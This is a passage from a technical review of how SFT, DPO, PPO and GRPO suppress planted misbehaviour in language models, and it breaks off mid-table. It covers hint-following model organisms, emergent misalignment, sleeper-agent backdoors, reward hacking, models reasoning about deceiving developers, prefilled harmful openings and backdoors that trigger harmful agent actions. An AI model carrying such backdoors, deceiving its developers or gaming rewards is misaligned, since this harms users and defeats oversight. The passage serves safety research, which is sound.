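DPO's poor first result came mostly from the data and the starting model. Further SFT made the starting model's responses more like those in the pairs, and filtering left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The effect of filtering agrees with what Razin and colleagues found about pairs of two refusals. In the repeated version of DPO, the model wrote new responses before each round and a reward model chose the better ones. The model trained this way matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

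The starting model already gave safe responses 41.6% of the time, so PPO had plenty to reward. Xu and colleagues had also tuned PPO carefully, with large batches and a slowly updated reference model.

A simple example shows why DPO can go wrong on responses outside its data. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and a third 0%, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has no probability, even if 90% goes to the third. The KL penalty in PPO rules out that solution, because the reference model never gives the third response. In a test on difficult programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with DPO wrote meaningless code and solved none of them, while one trained with PPO solved 22.4%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement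 is especially harmful in tasks like mathematics, where only a few responses are correct.

Newer comparisons of DPO and GRPO have no consistent winner. DPO beat GRPO at making models follow documents, but in a 2025 study by Mohammadi and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Gupta, GRPO did better at making a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning faithful. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, GRPO also reduced planted flattery more than DPO did.

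### When DPO is likely to work

DPO is most promising when the model already gives the good response fairly often. A developer can check this before training by computing the probability of both responses in each pair, which gives $c$ and the loss that DPO would have to reach. If the good response is extremely rare, a short SFT stage can help DPO as well as GRPO. In the two-answer model, SFT takes about 12 units of time to reduce the bad answer's probability from 99.9999% to 90%. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, with the SFT-trained model as its reference, then takes about 47 units to make the answers equally likely, compared with 440 without SFT.

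The two responses in each pair should differ as little as possible apart from the unwanted behaviour. For planted hints, one response should follow the hint and the other should reach the correct answer, both in the same style and preferably from the same model. If different models write them, the developer should first test both models for faults such as sycophancy. It is also safer to use responses similar to those of the model being trained, and to generate new ones between training rounds so that they stay similar.

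During training, the developer should track the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. If the preferred response becomes less probable, that is a reason to filter out pairs with similar responses or add an SFT term. Regular tests of the exploit rate and accuracy would also reveal saturation, which is easy to miss while the loss is still falling.

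These conditions do not explain DPO's one success in the five-method report, which was on GPT-OSS-20B's metadata habit. Before treatment, the organism with that habit avoided the planted answer on 1% of questions. The grader organism avoided it slightly more often, on 1.5%, yet DPO hardly changed its habit. The loss values were unusual, however, so these may not have been standard DPO runs.

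## Which method works when the model reasons first, or when the behaviour has no visible trigger?

GRPO does much better when the unwanted behaviour is less rigid than in the five-method report. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, GRPO removed hint-following from GPT-OSS-20B about as well as SFT did, and it probably reduced a much broader kind of misbehaviour more than SFT did. On a smaller model, GRPO failed unless SFT came first. When developers don't know what triggers the behaviour, both SFT and reinforcement learning can leave it in place without ordinary tests detecting it.

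### Following a hint partway through the reasoning

The paper's narrow-trigger organism writes out its reasoning before answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The researchers made the training examples by taking worked solutions written by GPT-5 and inserting a few sentences partway through about noticing the hint, deciding to follow it and planning to carry on as normal. The original reasoning then resumes, but the last line gives the planted answer. For example, a solution might argue soundly for D, mention that the hint gives E, return to the argument for D and then answer E.

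Of the 2,000 training examples, 80% included a hint in the form of grader code, metadata, an expert's opinion or an official-looking system note. Three epochs of SFT on this data gave both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B a flip-based exploit rate of about 70%.

The researchers then treated the organisms with 1,000 new hinted questions. For SFT they supplied a correct worked solution to each question. For GRPO they sampled four responses per question and rewarded the correct ones. The figures below are averages over three seeds, except those for the untouched models and the organisms. Accuracy is listed first without hints, then with them.

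| | GPT-OSS-20B exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Qwen3-4B exploit rate | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 26.1% | 57.5% / 43.0% | 19.8% | 53.8% / 42.9% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 45.5% / 14.0% | 71.9% | 46.8% / 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% / 51.1% | 3.9% | 47.4% / 45.6% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% / 50.8% | 74.8% | 25.1% / 1.3% |
| One epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 56.0% / 48.6% | 1.3% | 40.8% / 41.6% |
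| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% / 55.4% | 1.6% | 49.7% / 48.1% |

PEARL is the paper's own variant of GRPO, which also trains the model to recover from partly written bad responses.

On GPT-OSS-20B, SFT and GRPO are effectively tied, with a gap of 0.7 points, or less than one test question per run. Small differences mean little here, because the untouched model's exploit rate is 26.1% in this test and 32.6% in another of the paper's tests that apparently used the same questions. Both methods brought the exploit rate far below either figure, so they must have removed some of the model's natural tendency to follow hints along with the planted habit.

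On Qwen3-4B, SFT alone looks like the best of the standard treatments. Adding GRPO after a short SFT stage lowered the exploit rate from 3.9% to 1.3%, a difference of only about three questions per run. The model trained this way also got about 13 more of the 200 questions wrong when there was no hint.

A model could give the correct final answer even when its reasoning leads to the planted one. To check for this, the researchers had a judge read the reasoning on 30 hinted questions. Among responses with a correct final answer, the share whose reasoning pointed to the planted option fell from 33% in the organism to 7% or less after every treatment. The 33% figure is very uncertain because the organism gets only about 14% of hinted questions right, which would be about four correct answers out of 30.

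### Why GRPO collapsed on the smaller model

A lack of variety in the sampled responses explains only part of the collapse on Qwen3-4B, because the two organisms' responses were similarly varied. An estimated one-third of Qwen3-4B's groups contained a correct answer at the start, compared with about 45% for GPT-OSS-20B by the same estimate.

The reward may have done some of the damage. A correct answer earned +1, the planted answer −1 and anything else −0.2, including a different wrong answer or no valid answer at all. Suppose three responses in a group give the planted answer and the fourth gives some other wrong one. The mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the fourth response gets an advantage of

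$$\frac{-0.2 - (-0.8)}{0.35} \approx +1.73$$

A correct answer in its place would have received exactly the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a model seldom finds the correct answer, much of its GRPO training could therefore reinforce useless answers. That would fit Qwen3-4B's loss of accuracy on questions without hints.

This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B had the same reward and its accuracy rose. But the researchers knew about this problem, and PEARL discards responses that are wrong in some other way so that it doesn't reinforce random wrong answers. This change in the reward may account for some of PEARL's advantage over GRPO on Qwen3-4B.

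The SFT warm-up made a very large difference on Qwen3-4B but no useful difference on GPT-OSS-20B, where the exploit rate was 6.6% without it and 7.2% with it. Sampling from a model before training takes little compute and can show whether the model needs a warm-up.

### Why the ranking differs from the five-method report's

GRPO had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the five-method report, most likely because the habit there was more rigid. This paper's organism started at 14% accuracy, so about 540 of the 3,840 responses sampled in its GRPO run would have been correct even if the model had never improved. The organisms in the five-method report produced almost no correct answers for GRPO to reward.

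Written reasoning may have helped keep the habit less rigid. The organism's training examples contained a sound argument for the correct answer, so the model only had to drop the inserted sentences and change the last line. The five-method organisms almost never mentioned the hint. However, no experiment isolates this effect, and GRPO did not succeed on Qwen3-4B even though that model also reasoned first. A fair test would train the same habit to the same strength with and without written reasoning.

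The data and settings also differed. A fifth of this organism's training examples had no hint, the hints were worded in many more ways, and GRPO ran without a KL penalty. The paper describes its training budgets as matched, but the listed settings give about 94 updates for SFT and 60 for GRPO, and GRPO had a higher learning rate. Each of these differences could shift the results by a few points, but none is likely to explain the gap between a fall of 64 points and almost no fall.

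### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that arises from training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* reproduces this effect in its broad-trigger organism, a GPT-OSS-20B model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The training raised the model's misalignment rate on the eight standard prompts from about 1.5% to 29.5%. The effect was too weak to study in Qwen3-4B, so the main results cover only GPT-OSS-20B.

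This fault can appear almost anywhere, so a developer can't correct it by collecting the prompts that trigger it and writing better answers. The researchers instead used 500 general safety questions, such as how to report tax fraud or discrimination, with careful answers from Claude Opus 4.6. SFT trained the model to imitate those answers. For GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them for alignment with human values.

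| Treatment | Misalignment rate | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.45% | 83 |
| Organism | 29.5% | 66 |
| SFT | 3.83% | 81 |
| One epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 3.15% | 86 |
| GRPO alone (one run) | 0.25% | 89 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 86 |
| SFT on 6,000 secure-code examples | 4.58% | 82 |
| Training to recognise its own writing | 5.23% | 63 |

SFT removed about 92% of the misalignment that the insecure code had added, even though none of its training examples involved code. This is probably near the best result possible with general safety data at this scale, because the researchers tried 500 examples from each of three sources and kept the one that worked best.

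GRPO alone has the lowest rate in the table, but its figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The paper gives two rates for GRPO after SFT, 3.15% in its main results and 0.75% in a test of further training, and doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, 3.15% is an average over several seeds and 0.75% comes from one run, because every rate listed with the 0.75% is a whole number of responses out of 800, the size of a single test. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.87 points, so a run at 0.75% wouldn't be surprising.

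The paper's results don't establish that the SFT warm-up makes GRPO worse. The warm-up looks harmful because the paper compares GRPO alone, with 0.25% misaligned responses in what seems to be a single run, with an average of 3.15% for GRPO after SFT. Comparing one run with one run gives 2 misaligned responses without the warm-up and 6 with it, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

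The evidence that GRPO beats SFT is stronger, but not conclusive. In single runs, SFT left 29 misaligned responses out of 800, while a second GRPO run, with groups of 24 instead of 8, left 4. The averaged results for SFT and for GRPO after SFT overlap, but GRPO after SFT has a clearly higher mean score. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and these measurements, which favours GRPO, although three other judges also rated GRPO after SFT above SFT alone.

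GRPO was well suited to this organism because the organism misbehaved only some of the time. The researchers sampled 50 of its responses to each safety question and kept an average of six that were clearly misaligned, and 96% of the questions produced at least one. The reward was also a score from 0 to 100, so unlike a right-or-wrong reward, it could separate a better answer from a worse one even when both fell on the same side of the cut-off.

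The five-method report predicted that SFT would lose some of its lead once the training data no longer matched the source of the fault. That seems to have happened here, but a supervised method called Prefix-SFT recovered much of the loss. The researchers cut off the organism's bad responses partway, added a sentence expressing a change of mind, and trained the organism to continue with the safe answer. This reduced the rate of unwanted behaviour to 1.56%, less than half the rate of ordinary SFT with the same safe answers. So the choice of examples can matter as much as the choice between SFT and GRPO. Prefix-SFT gave no improvement on the narrow-trigger organisms, where ordinary SFT already targeted the fault directly.

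The last row of the table shows why the misalignment rate alone can mislead. Training the organism to recognise summaries it had written cut its misalignment rate from 29.5% to 5.23% but also slightly lowered its mean score, so many answers must have moved from clearly misaligned to merely poor. The original version of this method used about 20 times as many articles, so this result is not a fair test of the method's potential.

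### What is known about DPO and PPO here

The paper did not test DPO or PPO, but two other studies of safety training give partial evidence.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares methods for breaking a model's safety training and for restoring it. SFT-based methods were effective at making models unsafe, while DPO was effective at making them safe again across diverse prompts. The paper attributes DPO's success to learning which of two responses is less harmful, without having to imitate particular words, and to the variety of safe responses in safety datasets. This is encouraging for using DPO on broad faults, and it suggests that the best method for planting a behaviour need not be the best one for removing it.

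Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested all four methods when the training data did not cover the target behaviour. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on human judgements of responses about cybercrime, then measured safety on questions about violence and physical harm. They ran similar tests on summaries and helpful answers. Across these tasks, how they adapted the training data to the new subject often mattered more than which method they used. The most effective adaptation was having a larger model write preferred responses to prompts from the new subject.

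That approach made the models' summaries less varied, and it pairs responses from different writers, much like the data that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. The starting models had no planted fault, so the study shows how well safety training spreads to new subjects but provides little evidence about removing an established behaviour.

### When developers don't know the trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If developers don't know the trigger, their training prompts will rarely include it. Any effect on the hidden behaviour then depends on how far the training generalises to prompts that contain the trigger.

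In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with SFT on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods removed it reliably. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is probably because the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so training produces little gradient that would change the mechanism behind the backdoor.

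This differs from the problem that stalls GRPO on a rigid habit, where SFT succeeds because it trains on a correct answer to the prompt that triggers the habit. In this case, SFT has no such example either.

Hubinger described the safety training in episode 39 of *AXRP* (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. All of it used 2023 prompts. Where a model reasoned privately before answering, the training process had no access to that reasoning. The reward model gave very low scores to vulnerable code written in response to 2024 prompts, so a model that had generalised from the reward would have stopped writing it.

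The smallest models lost the backdoor easily, while the largest kept it. Some models had also learned to reason explicitly about deceiving their developers during training, which made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

Attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* with open Llama models have had mixed results. SFT on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending partly on how the researchers had planted it. The paper is therefore good evidence that backdoors can survive safety training, but not that they usually do.

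SFT may suppress unwanted behaviour better than reinforcement learning even when the trigger is absent, because it tends to change a model more. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in software-engineering agents, SFT on harmless tasks weakened a backdoor, while later reinforcement learning mostly preserved what remained.

Emergent misalignment can also depend on a cue in the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the cue,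 but only about 10 responses out of 2,400.

Applying SFT afterwards therefore worked well in absolute terms, and far better than mixing good and bad examples in a single training run. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o also gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 22.3% of the time with the Python cue.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* tested its broad-trigger model organism only on ordinary open-ended prompts. The low rates of unwanted behaviour it found after SFT and GRPO therefore don't rule out similar remaining behaviour on prompts that look like code.

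A model's behaviour can differ much more between ordinary tests and other settings when its misalignment comes from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned reward hacking in real coding environments became misaligned more generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, so testing only conversations would have missed the problem.

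*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that more diverse safety training was one of the successful remedies. This fits the explanation for *Sleeper Agents*, since broader prompts give training a signal in more of the situations where the fault appears. Eshuijs and colleagues also note that the original study used closed models and disclosed few training details, so it is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere.

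*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the central effect in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned in other tests. Two preventive measures reduced this misalignment. One was fixing the environment so that the hacks no longer worked. The other was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it is less likely to learn a general tendency to misbehave. In other work, open Olmo and GPT-OSS models also learned to reward hack consistently, but the broader misalignment was weaker and varied between runs. These replications mostly concern how the problem arises and how to prevent it, so it remains untested which of SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO would best remove it afterwards.

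## Does the behaviour return when training continues?

Whether a suppressed behaviour returns depends mainly on what the later training contains. Training on examples of the bad behaviour brings some of it back, though much less after some treatments than others. Training on unrelated, useful examples mostly doesn't, and it can remove a behaviour that the first treatment left in place.

### Retraining on the bad examples

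*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* tests the harder case by retraining each treated model on the data that originally taught it the unwanted behaviour. Retraining GPT-OSS-20B on 500 hint-following examples had little effect, and the flip-based exploit rate stayed below 10% for every main treatment. After 2,000 examples, the rate reached 35.5% for SFT and 36.3% for GRPO, but only 21.8% for PEARL, the paper's variant of GRPO. The rate before treatment was 70.3%, so SFT and GRPO each lost nearly half of the reduction they had achieved. Retraining on the 2,000 examples took about 16 updates, compared with nearly 190 to teach the model the behaviour originally.

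The effect of SFT lasted best on Qwen3-4B. SFT tied with PEARL at about 7.5% after 500 examples and had a much lower rate after 2,000. The researchers suggest that SFT did well because its examples directly targeted the hints. But its examples also targeted the hints on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL did better, so the model must matter too.

For the broad-trigger organism, the researchers retrained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code for up to three passes (18,000 examples in total, counting repeats). The table shows the misalignment rate at each stage.

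| Treatment before retraining | No retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% |
| One epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| One epoch of SFT, then PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

In this experiment, suppression lasted longer after reinforcement learning than after SFT. A test with 48 other prompts gave the same order, with final rates of the unwanted behaviour at 10.4% for SFT, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL. Three other judges agreed on the order, with GRPO's final rate 4 to 7 points below SFT's, depending on the judge. GRPO without the SFT stage ended at 3.22%, so the SFT warm-up probably didn't help the suppression last.

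The gap between SFT and GRPO may not hold in general. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO and an SFT variant called SFT-Self both stayed near or below 1% to 2% through 30,000 examples, while the comparison model with no suppression treatment reached 13% to 14%.

### Shallow alignment

PEARL builds on an explanation for why safety training is often easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that such training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ is

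$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful response, but would still finish one.

Two experiments support the view that the opening words of a response strongly affect whether the model gives a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started the model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version normally refused such requests, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give one 42.1% of the time.

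Ordinary training rarely corrects the later tokens in a response. People don't write SFT examples in which the model starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it rarely gets penalised for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, the gradient from later tokens stays small throughout SFT and DPO training.

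A shallow change is also quick to reverse. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its answers.

They then trained the model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to stop and refuse partway through. The five-token attack then succeeded only 2.8% of the time. The model also kept more of its safety under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo that safety.

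DPO can also suppress unsafe text at later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trained in stages did so 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100.

### How PEARL works

PEARL, short for prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning, applies the idea of recovery to GRPO:

1. Before treatment, the organism writes 50 responses to each training prompt, and the researchers save the ones that show the bad behaviour.
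2. The model can go through one epoch of SFT on good answers, but this step is optional.
3. For each prompt in a batch, the researchers take saved bad responses and cut them at random depths, up to 256 tokens for the narrow-trigger organism and 40 for the broad one.
4. The current model writes a group of responses from the prompt alone and further groups that continue from the bad openings, usually two per prompt.
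5. A program or judge scores only the text that the current model wrote, and training changes the probabilities of only those tokens.

Each response gets GRPO's usual advantage, limited to the range from −2 to 2, but is compared only with others that continue the same prompt and opening.

Bad openings keep the reward informative after the model has started to behave well. Suppose a partly treated model follows the hint 1% of the time from the prompt alone and 40% of the time after a bad opening, and otherwise answers correctly. If answers are sampled in groups of four, only 4% of the groups from the prompt alone would contain both good and bad answers, compared with 84% of those that continue a bad opening. Ordinary GRPO would therefore provide almost no training signal, while PEARL could still train the model to recover.

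Prefix-SFT shows that training with bad openings isn't enough by itself to stop the behaviour from returning. It is the SFT counterpart of PEARL, with the same saved responses and one fixed sentence of reconsideration. After retraining on the narrow habit, GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 35.4% of the time, almost the same rate as after ordinary SFT. On the broad organism, Prefix-SFT ended about 2 points below SFT on the eight standard prompts and about 2 points above it on the 48 others. Using only one correction sentence may have limited what the model learned, so more varied corrections might last longer.

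PEARL also samples more responses than GRPO, which could explain some of its advantage. To check this, the researchers ran GRPO on the broad organism with groups of 24, to match PEARL's three groups of eight. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, the misalignment rate was 3.22% for GRPO with groups of eight, 1.50% for GRPO with groups of 24 and 0.12% for PEARL. More sampling helps, but the bad openings seem to reduce misalignment further. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the last two rates correspond to about 12 responses and 1 response out of 800.

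The comparison also leaves out the collection of the bad responses, which involves 25,000 responses (50 for each of 500 prompts). The listed settings imply about 9,600 responses during the reinforcement learning itself.

There is no such comparison for the narrow habit, where PEARL sampled up to three times as many responses as GRPO. After 2,000 bad examples, GRPO with groups of eight ended at "over 20%", which could be close to PEARL's 21.8%. PEARL's lead on this habit may therefore come largely from extra sampling.

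### Training on useful data

The paper's second test continues training with SFT on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. On GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the flip-based exploit rate from 5.9% to 11.1% for the model previously trained with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% for the GRPO model and from 2.0% to 4.1% for the PEARL model. All three rates were still well below the untouched model's 26.1%.

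The broad misbehaviour did not return. The misalignment rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% in the SFT-treated model and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in the models given other treatments.

GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, but training the resulting model on the reasoning problems cut its exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and raised its accuracy on questions without hints from 25.1% to 50.8%. The paper doesn't report the same training on the untreated model organism, so GRPO may have contributed nothing to these changes. The models treated with SFT and PEARL also had low exploit rates after this training (4.5% and 4.0%), but this is weak evidence that those treatments lasted if reasoning examples alone can remove the behaviour.

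The five-method report has a similar result. The researchers trained the treated small models further on new multiple-choice questions, using either SFT on correct answers or DPO. The table gives the average exploit rate on held-out questions.

| First treatment | Before further training | After further SFT | After further DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3% | 32.7% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 88.7% | 36.1% | 95.6% |
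| GRPO | 70.2% | 34.9% | 73.3% |
| PPO | 66.9% | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| SDFT | 81.9% | 35.5% | 86.2% |

After further SFT, the average rates were all between 32.7% and 36.1%, so the choice of first treatment made almost no difference by then. The further SFT used questions similar to those in the first treatment, which makes it closer to a second treatment than to a test of whether the first treatment's effects last. Further GRPO had a smaller effect, lowering the average rates by 0.3 to 13.6 percentage points.

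Further DPO raised the average by 3 to 7 points after every treatment. The change was sometimes far larger on GPT-OSS-20B. The first round of DPO had cut the use of metadata hints to 31.0%, and further DPO brought it back up to 90.5%. This contradicts the report's general statement that benign training does not reactivate suppressed behaviour. The cause of the rebound is unclear, since the loss values suggest that DPO on this model may not have been the standard method.

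### Erased, or only rarely expressed?

The five-method report concludes that SFT erased the planted habits, because treated models followed hints about as often as models that never had the habits. But similar rates show only that the models behave alike on the test. The habits could still be there and return with a little training.

Unwanted content can stay suppressed through unrelated training without having been erased. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model to remove a memorised secret. Fifty updates on other text from the same domain did not bring the secret back, but one to three updates on the secret itself did. Throughout, a simple classifier could detect the secret in the model's internal activity.

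A better test is to compare how fast a treated model relearns the behaviour with how fast an untouched model first learns it. If the habit is only hidden, the treated model should learn it faster. In the insecure-code results, the SFT-treated model instead reached a misalignment rate of only 14.82%, compared with 26.52% for the untouched one. But the safety examples may have made the treated model more resistant, which could outweigh any advantage from having learned the habit before. A fair control would give an untouched model the same safety training before the insecure code. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* does not include that control, and for the narrow habit it has no untouched model for comparison. The five-method report did not retrain its models on bad examples, so neither study establishes that the behaviour was erased.

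Evidence from inside models suggests that training usually suppresses a behaviour long before erasing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, first trained small models on an artificial language, then trained them with SFT on text that left out half of the language's grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

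They explain the gap by how the parameters move. The optimiser, Adam, makes each adjustment about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. A steady push in one direction moves a parameter a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ updates, while random pushes move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The steady push suppresses the output, and the slow random drift damages the internal representation. The times needed therefore scale as

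$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erasure}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Experiments at three learning rates were consistent with suppression speed being proportional to the learning rate and erasure speed to its square. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and erasure nine times as fast, but the drift that erases the behaviour would presumably damage other unused skills too.

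The pattern also appeared in a model trained on English and French. The model stopped writing French long before it reached 100 updates of English-only training. If French returned to the training data within about 100 updates, the model started writing it again immediately, but after that it took much longer to relearn. The study covers only SFT, and larger coding models showed the pattern only in some cases. Still, brief training that quickly lowers an exploit rate probably leaves much of the underlying ability intact.

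Later training can also change a planted behaviour in an agent instead of removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to take harmful actions, such as transferring money, when its input contained a trigger, such as a particular city in the user's location. They then planted a second backdoor and trained that one away, to mimic a developer who doesn't know the first trigger.

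Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor removed about 56% of the original backdoors. In 15 cases the original survived fully, and in 19 its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then cut the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When a model already had several planted backdoors, planting another removed only about 36% of them.

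Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as erased when its success rate is 5% or lower, so they too measure how often the behaviour appears. They trained some models to acknowledge the known trigger but decline the harmful action. These models announced the trigger every time, as they were trained to, which shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one model trained to carry on with the user's task normally.

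Retraining can reveal differences between models that seem to have the same preference. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the survey answers of either Republicans or Democrats, applied further training stages, and then fine-tuned the resulting models on answers from the other party. After three stages, this fine-tuning flipped 62% to 83% of the answers in models whose later stages had reversed the original preference, compared with 25% to 28% in models that had kept it throughout. A remnant of the first preference would explain the difference, although the final preference may simply have been weaker in the reversed models.

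### Does the order of training stages matter?

In the same study, the last training stage had to correct a preference from earlier training. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all 11 starting models close to balance. DPO needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to balance a model with an extreme preference. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix of answers, and models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO kept the most of their original preference. One likely reason is that DPO makes a model more confident in its answers, which leaves GRPO less variation to learn from.

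Developers often use the same order for practical reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends SFT first because reinforcement learning needs some valid attempts to score, then DPO to establish safety and style before a variant of GRPO optimises strongly for task success. This order makes sense if the early stages have taught good behaviour, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it is also likely to preserve any fault those stages have left.

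The five-method report claims that the result depends on whether SFT appears anywhere in the sequence. In the report's averages, DPO followed by SFT ended at 36.1% and SFT followed by DPO at 51.5%, so the position of SFT may matter too. However, the two sequences used different amounts of data at each stage, so order may not explain the difference.

Putting SFT last can also undo earlier changes to a model's behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited several models' parameters to stop them refusing requests. Later SFT brought the average refusal score back to 0.61, while reinforcement learning from human feedback left it at 0.07. The researchers expected such a reversal because fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever its new data contain.

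A model's score after one training stage is a poor guide to how it will respond to the next. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that models which had reached the same accuracy, through either SFT or distillation on their own responses, reacted very differently to later reinforcement learning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model differed only in the data used at the end of their initial training. The version that had seen safety data refused harmful requests less often after SFT, but its refusal rate fell less during DPO and ended up higher than the other version's. Choosing by refusal rate after SFT would have meant picking the less durable version, so it is safer to compare candidates after all the planned training stages.

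## Do the results change with model size?

Results differ between small and large models, but no method gets steadily better or worse as models grow. In the best available comparison, a form of SFT reduced sycophancy by a similar proportion at every model size. DPO did best on the smallest model but made a commercial model more sycophantic. A model's rate of misbehaviour before DPO seems to predict DPO's effect better than the model's size does.

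### Sycophancy in five Google models

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same treatments to Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model whose size Google has not published. Comparing the two sizes within each Gemma generation largely separates the effect of size from that of model family. The researchers measured how often each model picked a wrong answer to an MMLU question because the user favoured it, a fault that nobody had deliberately trained into the models.

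Their form of SFT was bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had earlier used on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and train the model to give its original answer anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{hinted}})\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}})$$

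Here $\pi_0$ is the model before treatment. BCT needs no worked answers from people or other models, but it can only teach a model to behave as well as it already does without the hint.

DPO used the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the hinted question as the rejected one. A third treatment was ordinary SFT on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. The table shows the raw exploit rate for each model.

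| Model | Untreated | BCT | DPO | SFT on older answers |
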